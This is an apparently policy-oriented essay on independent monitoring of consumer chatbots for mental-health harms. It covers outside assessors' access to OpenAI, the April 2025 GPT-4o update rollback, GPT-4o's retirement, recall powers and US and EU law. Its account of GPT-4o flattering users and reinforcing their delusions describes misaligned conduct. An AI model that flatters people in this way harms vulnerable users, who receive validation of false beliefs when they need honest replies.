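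The terms still show what a large AI company will accept. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any requests they make for further access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive an uncensored copy of its findings. The formal route for disputes ends inside the foundation that controls OpenAI, not with a regulator.

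Critics say the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could discourage employees like the safety researchers who wanted break reminders. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

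By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could at least say so publicly during the assessment, which matters when the company controls the access.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Disclosure alone may not be enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a company offering its evaluator a much better-paid job halfway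 through the assessment. In a real case, the chair of VIGOR's board accepted a consulting contract from Merck while patients were still in the trial.

### Who controls publication?

In an earlier review in 2025, METR, one of the four assessors, examined how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could adapt gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, for biological or cyber attacks. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. A confidentiality agreement required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

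OpenAI asked METR for one substantial cut, to a passage that mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR removed the passage and says that its conclusions did not change. But the passage concerned METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous, the only one of its six most urgent recommendations that it did not count as fully implemented. OpenAI may only have wanted to protect a draft. Still, readers lost some of the evidence on that recommendation, and they know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

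The rules have since improved. In the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were confidential. Under the 2026 pilots, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

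*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit if it were publicised, but less sense for a chatbot that reinforces delusions, because users and their families could protect themselves if they knew. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction. It treats most harm to users' well-being as a behavioural flaw and reserves the traditional practice of warning the developer first mainly for security problems.

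### Privacy, trade secrets and trust

Many users would hate a stranger reading their conversations, even for a good cause. But people already read some ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, as *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) showed using leaked documents and real prompts. OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors for this work and acknowledges that sensitive details may remain after it anonymises the conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

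This doesn't justify adding more readers, but it weakens the argument that a company must refuse a monitor to keep conversations private. Reading a few hundred conversations under strict rules would add little to the existing exposure, though users should still know about it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data has the duty to inform them, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

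Trade secrets are a more limited problem. A monitor does not need a model's code or training methods. A change log can give the date of an update, its purpose and how many users received it. Product experiments are more sensitive, because they could show competitors which features keep people talking. The monitor could discuss those results in private, as trial boards do in closed sessions. But a company can also call an embarrassing result a trade secret, so someone other than the company should settle disputes about what to remove.

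The most serious worry is that people would confide less if they knew outsiders might read their conversations. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she kept from her parents and her therapist. Under monitoring, someone like her might tell nobody.

To reduce that risk, a company could promise that monitors will never learn users' names, contact their families or pass conversations to the police. But a monitor who came across someone in immediate danger could then only send the case number back to the company and hope that its staff acted in time. It would still be worth finding out how much users care about such a promise. Before monitoring began, a company could show randomly chosen groups of users different explanations of the plan, then ask in an anonymous survey whether they would still tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

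## What would it mean to stop a chatbot already in use?

A clinical trial board that finds serious harm can recommend ending the trial. If a monitor concluded from a sample of conversations that a chatbot was making some users' mental health worse, switching it off would affect far more people than ending a trial does, including some who rely on the product. The monitor would also know much less than a trial board about what happened to users afterwards.

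### Why a trial is easier to end

The women in the tamoxifen trial had agreed to join a study that would end, and their doctors could advise them on what to take next. A popular chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users. They have no reason to expect an end date, and often no clinician knows they are using it.

A trial board also has some idea of how patients will do without the drug, because it has watched a comparison group go without it. A chatbot company has no such group, and if it withdraws a product from everyone at once, it loses the chance to create one. Unless the danger is urgent, the company could first withdraw the product from a random tenth of users, then survey both groups before going further.

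Patients can rarely get an experimental drug outside its trial, but a chatbot user can open a rival app within minutes. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, according to research reviewed in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). If the rival app is more dangerous, withdrawing a chatbot could increase overall harm even as the harm figures of the company that withdrew it improve.

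### From a warning to a withdrawal

A monitor could recommend several smaller steps before a withdrawal. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Action | How fast it works | How easily the company can undo it | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users or parents | Hours to publish, but many people may not read it | Easily, though the fear may last | A credible signal, without proof of cause |
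| Changed default, such as a less flattering tone | Hours to days | Easily | Sampled conversations that show poor replies |
| Suspension of one feature, such as romantic role-play | Hours to days | Easily in technical terms, but users may feel that their companion has changed | Confirmed harm linked to the feature, or a few severe cases with a plausible explanation |
| Limits for minors | Days to weeks, because the company has to work out who is a minor | Fairly easily | Signs of serious harm to minors, even if adults seem unaffected |
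| Paused rollout | At once | Completely | Testers' doubts, or worse results among the first users |
| Rollback to the earlier version | About a day | Easily, if few people have grown used to the new version | Plainly dangerous replies, or a clear rise in harm since the update |
| Withdrawal | Minutes, or weeks with notice | With difficulty, since users leave and the company may close | Strong evidence of serious harm that smaller steps have not fixed |

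Pausing a rollout greatly disrupts a company's plans but takes almost nothing from users, because they have never used the new model. For the same reason, OpenAI could shelve adult mode with little effect on users. A pause therefore requires less evidence than removing a product people already have.

Even a small technical change to a chatbot can feel like a large loss to its users. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might move emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Some users complained that this interrupted conversations with a model they preferred for emotional support. Do and colleagues count such restrictions as a break in the user's relationship with the chatbot, even though the chatbot is still available.

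Changes that are easy to undo also have a drawback. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions, found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion. A company that suspends a feature should therefore tell users when it will decide whether to bring it back.

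Companies could also close a product to new users while current users keep it, much as a clinical hold can do with a trial drug. This would prevent new dependence without suddenly cutting anyone off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one rollback in unusual detail. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that combined several changes to training. One rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

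The update then went through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Expert testers chatted with the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.
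- A small share of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. They seemed to like it.

Users had approved of the update, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that people soon complained that the chatbot was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

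By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

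### Would a rule set in advance have helped?

The best chance to prevent the episode came before release. A rule could have required OpenAI to hold any release when testers raised a concern that no existing test covered, until someone had measured it. Under that rule, the update would not have gone out that Thursday, and users would have lost very little from the delay. But the testers were mainly worried about tone, so a follow-up test might have measured the wrong thing.

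A rule based on the A/B test would probably have approved the update, because the test measured whether people liked the replies. A stopping boundary based on signs of psychosis would have been more relevant, but the results of a small test might not have crossed it. With 100,000 users in each group and the 0.07% weekly rate that OpenAI later estimated, the company would expect to flag about 70 people on the old version in a week. If the update raised that by 30%, to 91, z would be only about 1.7.

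After release, a threshold for complaints might have led OpenAI to roll back the update a day or two sooner. The threshold would have to allow for the complaints that follow almost any update, or OpenAI would keep reversing harmless ones.

None of these rules would have detected a harm that took weeks to develop. The previous version would also have counted as safe under them, but going back to an earlier model removes only the problems that the update added. Allan Brooks's weeks-long delusion began after OpenAI had started the rollback, and in later tests by Transluce, GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in most conversations with simulated users.

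OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. That promise would have covered this case, but OpenAI did not set a threshold, and like a trial's sponsor, it still makes the final decision.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI next tried to replace GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users without warning. Some people valued GPT-4o enough to protest, and the company restored access within days.

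In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from that month's #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for things such as work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai argues that being denied a choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

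On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

The protests peaked around the retirement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions. They could do so partly because GPT-4o was still available to software developers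 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). These versions might lack ChatGPT's safeguards, and a monitor watching ChatGPT would not see them.

Protest posts show that people were upset, but not how badly the changes affected them. Do and colleagues tried to measure the distress caused by 19 shutdowns, restrictions and other changes to chatbots, using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. They used software to look for signs of distress in the 90 days before each change and the two weeks after it. For a typical change, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by about 11%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase was larger when the change removed something that users' relationships with the chatbot depended on.

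This is a warning sign, but it is not evidence that suicide attempts increased. The researchers mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, and people who post in a chatbot's forum may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The software might also misclassify grief over a "dead" companion as suicidal thinking.

Users' grief over losing a chatbot seems real. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet.

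It is harder to know what this grief implies about the product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that responds well to emotions can lead people to oppose its retirement. People can suffer when they lose something, whether it was good for them or harming them, so their distress is a reason to stop a chatbot carefully but isn't enough to decide whether to stop it.

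### Tapering and notice

Doctors often have to end a treatment that a patient has come to depend on. Someone who suddenly stops taking a beta blocker such as metoprolol may have chest pain or a heart attack. In 2019 the FDA warned doctors not to stop opioids abruptly in dependent patients, after reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Doctors usually taper such drugs, lowering the dose in small steps over weeks or months and slowing down if the patient struggles. They stop a drug at once when continuing it is more dangerous than stopping, as in a severe allergic reaction.

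US law requires the makers of many essential drugs to notify the FDA at least six months before they permanently stop production, or as soon as they can if that isn't possible. This gives doctors and patients time to find an alternative.

Chatbot users get much less warning and help. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o, and Soulmate gave about a week's notice before shutting down. In 20 of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues catalogued, the company did not properly explain the change beforehand. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations or temporary access to the old version.

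Advance notice may make losing a chatbot less distressing. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were most attached. In Do and colleagues' own data, explaining a change in advance made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, which suggests that such help matters, but a sample of 19 changes is too small to be sure.

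Character.AI came closest to a taper in autumn 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending their access in late November. Some users still described the ban as "absolute hell", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. No comparison group lost access overnight, so nobody can tell whether the gradual approach helped. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. When the danger isn't immediate, a company could let users choose their last day within a set period.

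### The power to order a recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes treating dangerous companion chatbots like defective cars or medical devices. A government agency could take a chatbot off the market until its maker had made it safe, and companies would have to report harm to the agency. Her proposal also covers companion features in general products such as ChatGPT.

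Bernstein argues that having this power matters more than how often the agency uses it. Most recalls are voluntary. Carmakers often find a defect themselves, report it and fix it, knowing that a regulator can act if they don't. The threat of a clinical hold similarly gives drug companies a reason to listen to their trial boards.

Her argument is plausible, but the brief does not measure how much of this cooperation comes from the threat of a forced recall. Companies also recall products because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. She notes that carmakers did not make cars safer until the law required it, but this supports regulation in general more than recall powers in particular.

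Bernstein argues that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive currently loses users to competitors that don't. A recall power that covered every company would help with this problem. For companies based abroad, she suggests requiring Apple and Google to remove unsafe apps from their US app stores.

A company can recall a product without taking it away from users. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over its Autosteer feature by sending them a software update that added alerts and restrictions. A chatbot recall could likewise mean changing a default or suspending a feature.

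The conditions for returning to the market are the weakest part of the proposal. Bernstein would require the maker of a recalled chatbot to show that the product does not disrupt children's social development or erode adults' social skills. Slow harms are hard to detect, so this could take years, and the recall would in practice become a ban. A narrower condition would require the maker to fix the defect that led to the recall and show that the fix works.

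### Who may order a halt?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is mainly a legal and institutional problem, because a stop button is useful only if people know who may press it. He asks what it is technically possible to stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. His main concern is AI agents that act in the world and may resist being stopped, but the same questions apply to a chatbot.

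In April 2025, OpenAI had the technical means and the authority to stop the GPT-4o update. It had no rule for how much evidence would justify stopping it, and it gave testers' impressions less weight than users' ratings. An outside monitor would have had the same trouble if its rules had allowed it to act only on statistics.

Perez used two AI models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. In 972 of the 1,213 cases he kept, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and autonomous systems. Harmful chatbot replies seem closer to the first group, since a company can change its software remotely.

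These figures are rough because the two models agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, so the 80% includes some companies that acted too late.

A regulator can halt a product before it knows what is causing the harm, as US authorities did with Boeing's 737 MAX. They barred the plane from flying in March 2019, within days of a second fatal crash, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Passengers could usually take another plane in the meantime, but a lonely person may have no substitute for a chatbot. An emergency halt to a chatbot therefore needs an early review date as well as conditions for lifting it.

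An order can also affect more people than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until July 1. An order to protect children could likewise cut off adults if a company could not tell which users were children.

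### The danger of stopping too much

A monitor might overreact to a terrible news story. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Likewise, one death after conversations with a companion app does not show that all such apps are dangerous, or even that this one caused the death. But in April 2025, public complaints revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. A news story should be enough for a monitor to demand data within days and recommend a step that is easy to undo, but withdrawal should usually wait for the data.

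Stopping may also hurt people who have no other support. Suppose a companion app with 1 million users seriously harms one in 1,000 of them each year, and a sudden shutdown would put one in 200 into crisis. The shutdown would prevent 1,000 cases a year but cause 5,000 at once, so it would take five years to prevent as many cases as it caused. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a monitor should still have to estimate both rates before recommending a shutdown. Closing the app to new users would be a sensible first step.

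The monitor's own incentives could distort that estimate. If it leaves a chatbot running and a teenager dies, the public may blame it. If it removes a chatbot that was helping people cope, few will ever know who lost that help. This gives an independent monitor a reason to stop chatbots too often, though a monitor that depends on the company for its next appointment has a reason to stop them too rarely. Emergency halts could expire after a few weeks unless the monitor published its reasons for renewing them and what it had learned about the people who lost access.

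## Who could be given these powers under existing and proposed law?

To order an emergency halt to a chatbot, an overseer needs the legal authority to do so and a right to see the evidence. In the United States, no public body has both for the psychological effects of general chatbots. The European Commission has something close to both for the largest AI models, though its powers were not designed mainly to protect lonely or deluded users.

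Four kinds of body could plausibly hold these powers: a board that the company sets up under a charter, a private verifier licensed by the state, a health or product-safety regulator, and a public investigator like those that examine air crashes. Recent laws have given some of them parts of the job.

| Legal route | What companies must report, and to whom | From when | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
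| California's SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services, and suicide protocols, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Safeguards since January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 | A court, if an injured person sues |
| California's SB 1119, for under-18s | Summaries of outside audits, to the attorney general | Most duties from July 2027; first audits by January 2029 | A court, if the attorney general or a harmed child sues |
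| New York's companion law | No regular reports | Since November 2025 | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | Answers about safety testing, monitoring and children, to the FTC | Issued in September 2025 | Nobody, unless the FTC brings a separate case |
| State attorneys general's letter | Nothing compulsory | Sent in December 2025 | Nobody, unless a state sues |
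| US medical device rules | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, to the FDA, usually within 30 days | Already apply, but only to products intended for medical use | The FDA |
| EU AI Act, largest general models | Serious incidents and possible fixes, to the European Commission's AI Office | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities, within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities |

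### California's counts and audits

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include ChatGPT. But JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, warns that the law's many exemptions may let mainstream companies avoid it.

LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to report how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The state will publish the figures, but they will be hard to interpret. Referrals could rise because more users were suicidal, because the company got better at noticing them, or because it gained users. A company whose chatbot missed every crisis would report zero. The law also requires companies to measure suicidal thinking with "evidence-based methods", but the yearly report does not include those measurements.

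An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required regular independent audits and counts of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The final law includes none of these. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the bill changed at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games.

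SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, does much more for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Companies will have to assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Children will be limited to chatting for an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

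Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But the law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and offering the child a direct connection to a crisis line when the threat is credible and imminent.

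The record-keeping rule may be the most useful one for a monitor. After notifying a parent or learning that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves, a company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, so an investigator could read what the chatbot wrote. But offering the crisis line does not by itself trigger this duty, and the law doesn't require the company to report the case to the state.

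Auditors will check whether a company has followed the law, but a company could obey every rule while its teenage users were getting worse. The attorney general will receive a summary written by the company and can request the full report only for cause. The company may remove trade secrets and private details from that report, and the attorney general must keep it confidential. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to write regulations and publish an annual report on the audits. The committee expected these duties to be expensive, and neither is in the final law.

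A companion law, AB 1405, sets rules for the auditors, who must register with the state from 2029. An early draft would have barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. The final version also has a general ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence. These rules would probably have forbidden the consulting contract that VIGOR's chair accepted from Merck during the trial, but might have allowed the same contract a day after the trial ended.

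### Other states and the federal government

By the end of July 2026, 34 states had considered about 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 of the bills had become law. JCOTS found that most bills had similar provisions, such as reminders that the chatbot is not human and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. New York's law, which came before California's, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts.

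Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, doubts that the reminders help much. Her colleagues at the research institute Data & Society interviewed people who use chatbots for emotional support and found that they already knew they were not talking to a human. She wants companies to send attorneys general standard reports on how often their systems detect a crisis, how often they get it wrong, and how long they take to connect someone to human help. Companies would also have to document changes to their models. The reports could be very useful to a monitor.

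JCOTS instead proposes that companies report adverse incidents, including inappropriate replies to people in crisis, to Virginia's health and behavioural health departments. Community mental health services would separately supply data on crises linked to digital products, and officials could then check whether the two rose together. But this is only a recommendation, and JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

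In September 2025 the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry can't itself force them to change a product. Such studies typically take years to produce a report, according to *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, an essay by Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. In August 2026, JCOTS listed the inquiry but no findings.

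Three months after the FTC's orders, 42 state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies. Their letter, quoted by Au Yeung and colleagues, called "sycophantic and delusional" AI a danger to the public. It asked companies to let outside auditors publish findings without company approval, and to notify users who had received harmful replies. The companies could refuse these requests, but attorneys general can sue them. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board had sued the maker of Character.AI over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A judge could order changes in such cases, though probably long after the harm began. According to JCOTS, attorneys general also often have few staff to spare for this work.

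Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis information and reminders to take a break. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors. The SAFE BOTs Act would produce the most evidence, because it would fund a four-year government study of how chatbots affect young people's mental health. But it would also stop states from passing laws on the subjects it covers, some of which may need laws before the study is finished.

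Federal law can override state law, a power called pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, with an exception for child safety. JCOTS thinks the exception led several states to concentrate on minors. ABC News reported in June 2026 that states have kept legislating despite the order (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

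Two congressional drafts would go further than the order. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The override would probably spare a limit on how long children may chat, but it might block a duty to test models for reinforcing delusions before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would both override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the bill's definition of "unsafe" left out psychological harm, it could weaken California's protections without replacing them.

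### Should a chatbot count as a medical device?

In US law, a chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker must then report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and the FDA can order the device off the market. In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to handle mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used by children. Its advice does not bind the FDA, and it considered medical products rather than general chatbots.

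Device status would fill some of the gaps that California leaves. The FDA would receive reports of individual injuries, could demand evidence before a product went on sale, and could act without first winning a lawsuit. One provision of SB 1119 already relies on device status, allowing a chatbot to try to diagnose or treat a child only if it was designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a device.

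A company can avoid having its chatbot regulated as a medical device by telling users that it is not a therapist, even if millions of them use it as one. Lawmakers could base the rules on how people use a product, but then OpenAI might need the FDA's permission for changes to ChatGPT because some users talk to it about depression. A significant change to a device can require a new review lasting months. The FDA can approve some kinds of update in advance, though it would be hard to describe every future change to a general chatbot.

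These objections mostly concern approval before sale. Lawmakers could require chatbot companies to report deaths and serious injuries, as device makers do, without making them get each model approved.

### The European Union's incident reports

The EU's AI Act comes closer to this arrangement. Companies that make the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives them 10 days after a death and 15 days after serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first US company to sign the code.

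Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies. It can also require them to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers concern risks on a European scale, so one user's breakdown would probably not be enough to justify using them.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is another obstacle. The incident must have led "directly or indirectly" to the harm, whereas an adverse event in a drug trial counts whatever its cause. A chatbot company that sincerely believes a user would have become psychotic without the chatbot might not report the case, which would leave the AI Office with fewer cases to compare.

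The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, but most companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list. An amendment postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The manufacturer of a therapy app that counts as a medical device must already report serious incidents under European device law.

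### How medicines regulators order a change

The EU has a more developed system for medicines. Drug companies must report serious suspected side effects to a shared database within 15 days. The European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, or PRAC, meets monthly to examine possible safety problems found in those reports and in studies. Its members include experts from each country's regulator, independent scientists, and representatives of patients and health professionals.

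PRAC can ask a company for more data or a new study. It can also recommend a new warning, a restriction, or the suspension or withdrawal of a drug. Like a trial board, it can only recommend these measures, but its recommendations go to other regulators rather than to the company, and the European Commission can make the outcome legally binding across the EU.

In May 2025, PRAC confirmed suicidal thoughts as a side effect of finasteride, a drug for hair loss and enlarged prostates. It had found 313 relevant reports over about 270 million patient-years of use. Far more than 313 of these patients would have had suicidal thoughts without the drug, so PRAC could not rely on the reporting rate alone. It also considered the details of the cases and published research, decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and recommended stronger warnings. A chatbot regulator could likewise require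 a warning before anyone knew how common a harm was.

Withdrawal usually takes stronger evidence. In 2011, European regulators suspected that the cough medicine pholcodine could make people allergic to muscle relaxants used in surgery. The evidence was weak, so they required a study and left the medicine on sale for the 11 years they waited for the results. By 2022 the study had confirmed the risk, which lasted for up to a year after someone took the medicine. PRAC recommended withdrawal that December, and national regulators agreed within two weeks.

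For medicines, these powers depend on licensing, since regulators can change or revoke the licence. Chatbots are not licensed, so their regulator would need a separate power over products already in use, such as the recall power Bernstein proposes.

### Extending the Yellow Card scheme

Doctors in Britain have used the Yellow Card scheme to report suspected side effects since 1964, and patients and relatives can now use it too. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the scheme and also accepts reports about medical devices, including some apps. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest extending it to mental health harms from AI in general.

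They argue that the necessary knowledge is scattered: clinicians see patients but not how the model works, developers see conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have power but no signal to act on. Under their proposal, clinicians would report cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to fix the models, and regulators would check that the fixes had been made.

Extending the scheme would be fairly cheap, because the forms, staff and database already exist. It would also reach people whom companies miss, such as a mother who finds a transcript on her son's laptop. But by a common estimate, only about one in ten serious drug reactions is reported to the scheme, and the share for chatbot harms would probably be even lower at first. The MHRA would also receive complaints about products that it mostly has no power to change.

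Reports would be much more useful if the MHRA could follow them up. With the user's permission, it could ask the company for the conversation and the model version, which a relative is unlikely to have. Without that power, the scheme would mainly give researchers more unconfirmed reports.

### Licensed verifiers and star ratings

Newsom signed another California law, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Companies do not have to hire a verifier, and a verifier cannot order them to change anything.

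Companies have some incentive to take part, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can take account of an audit that met a recognised standard, though the audit does not settle the case. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets verifiers charge the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but need not report what they found.

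California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom wants the state to set goals for companion chatbots, such as not measurably increasing emotional dependency, and to let competing verifiers work out how to test them. Fathom answers the objection that nobody can yet measure dependency by arguing that a firm goal would push verifiers to find a way to measure it.

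The history of drug trials offers some support, since researchers developed a consistent way to classify suicidal events after the FDA asked for one. But the FDA chose a single method and applied it to every company's data. Competing verifiers could develop better tests or win customers by offering easier ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

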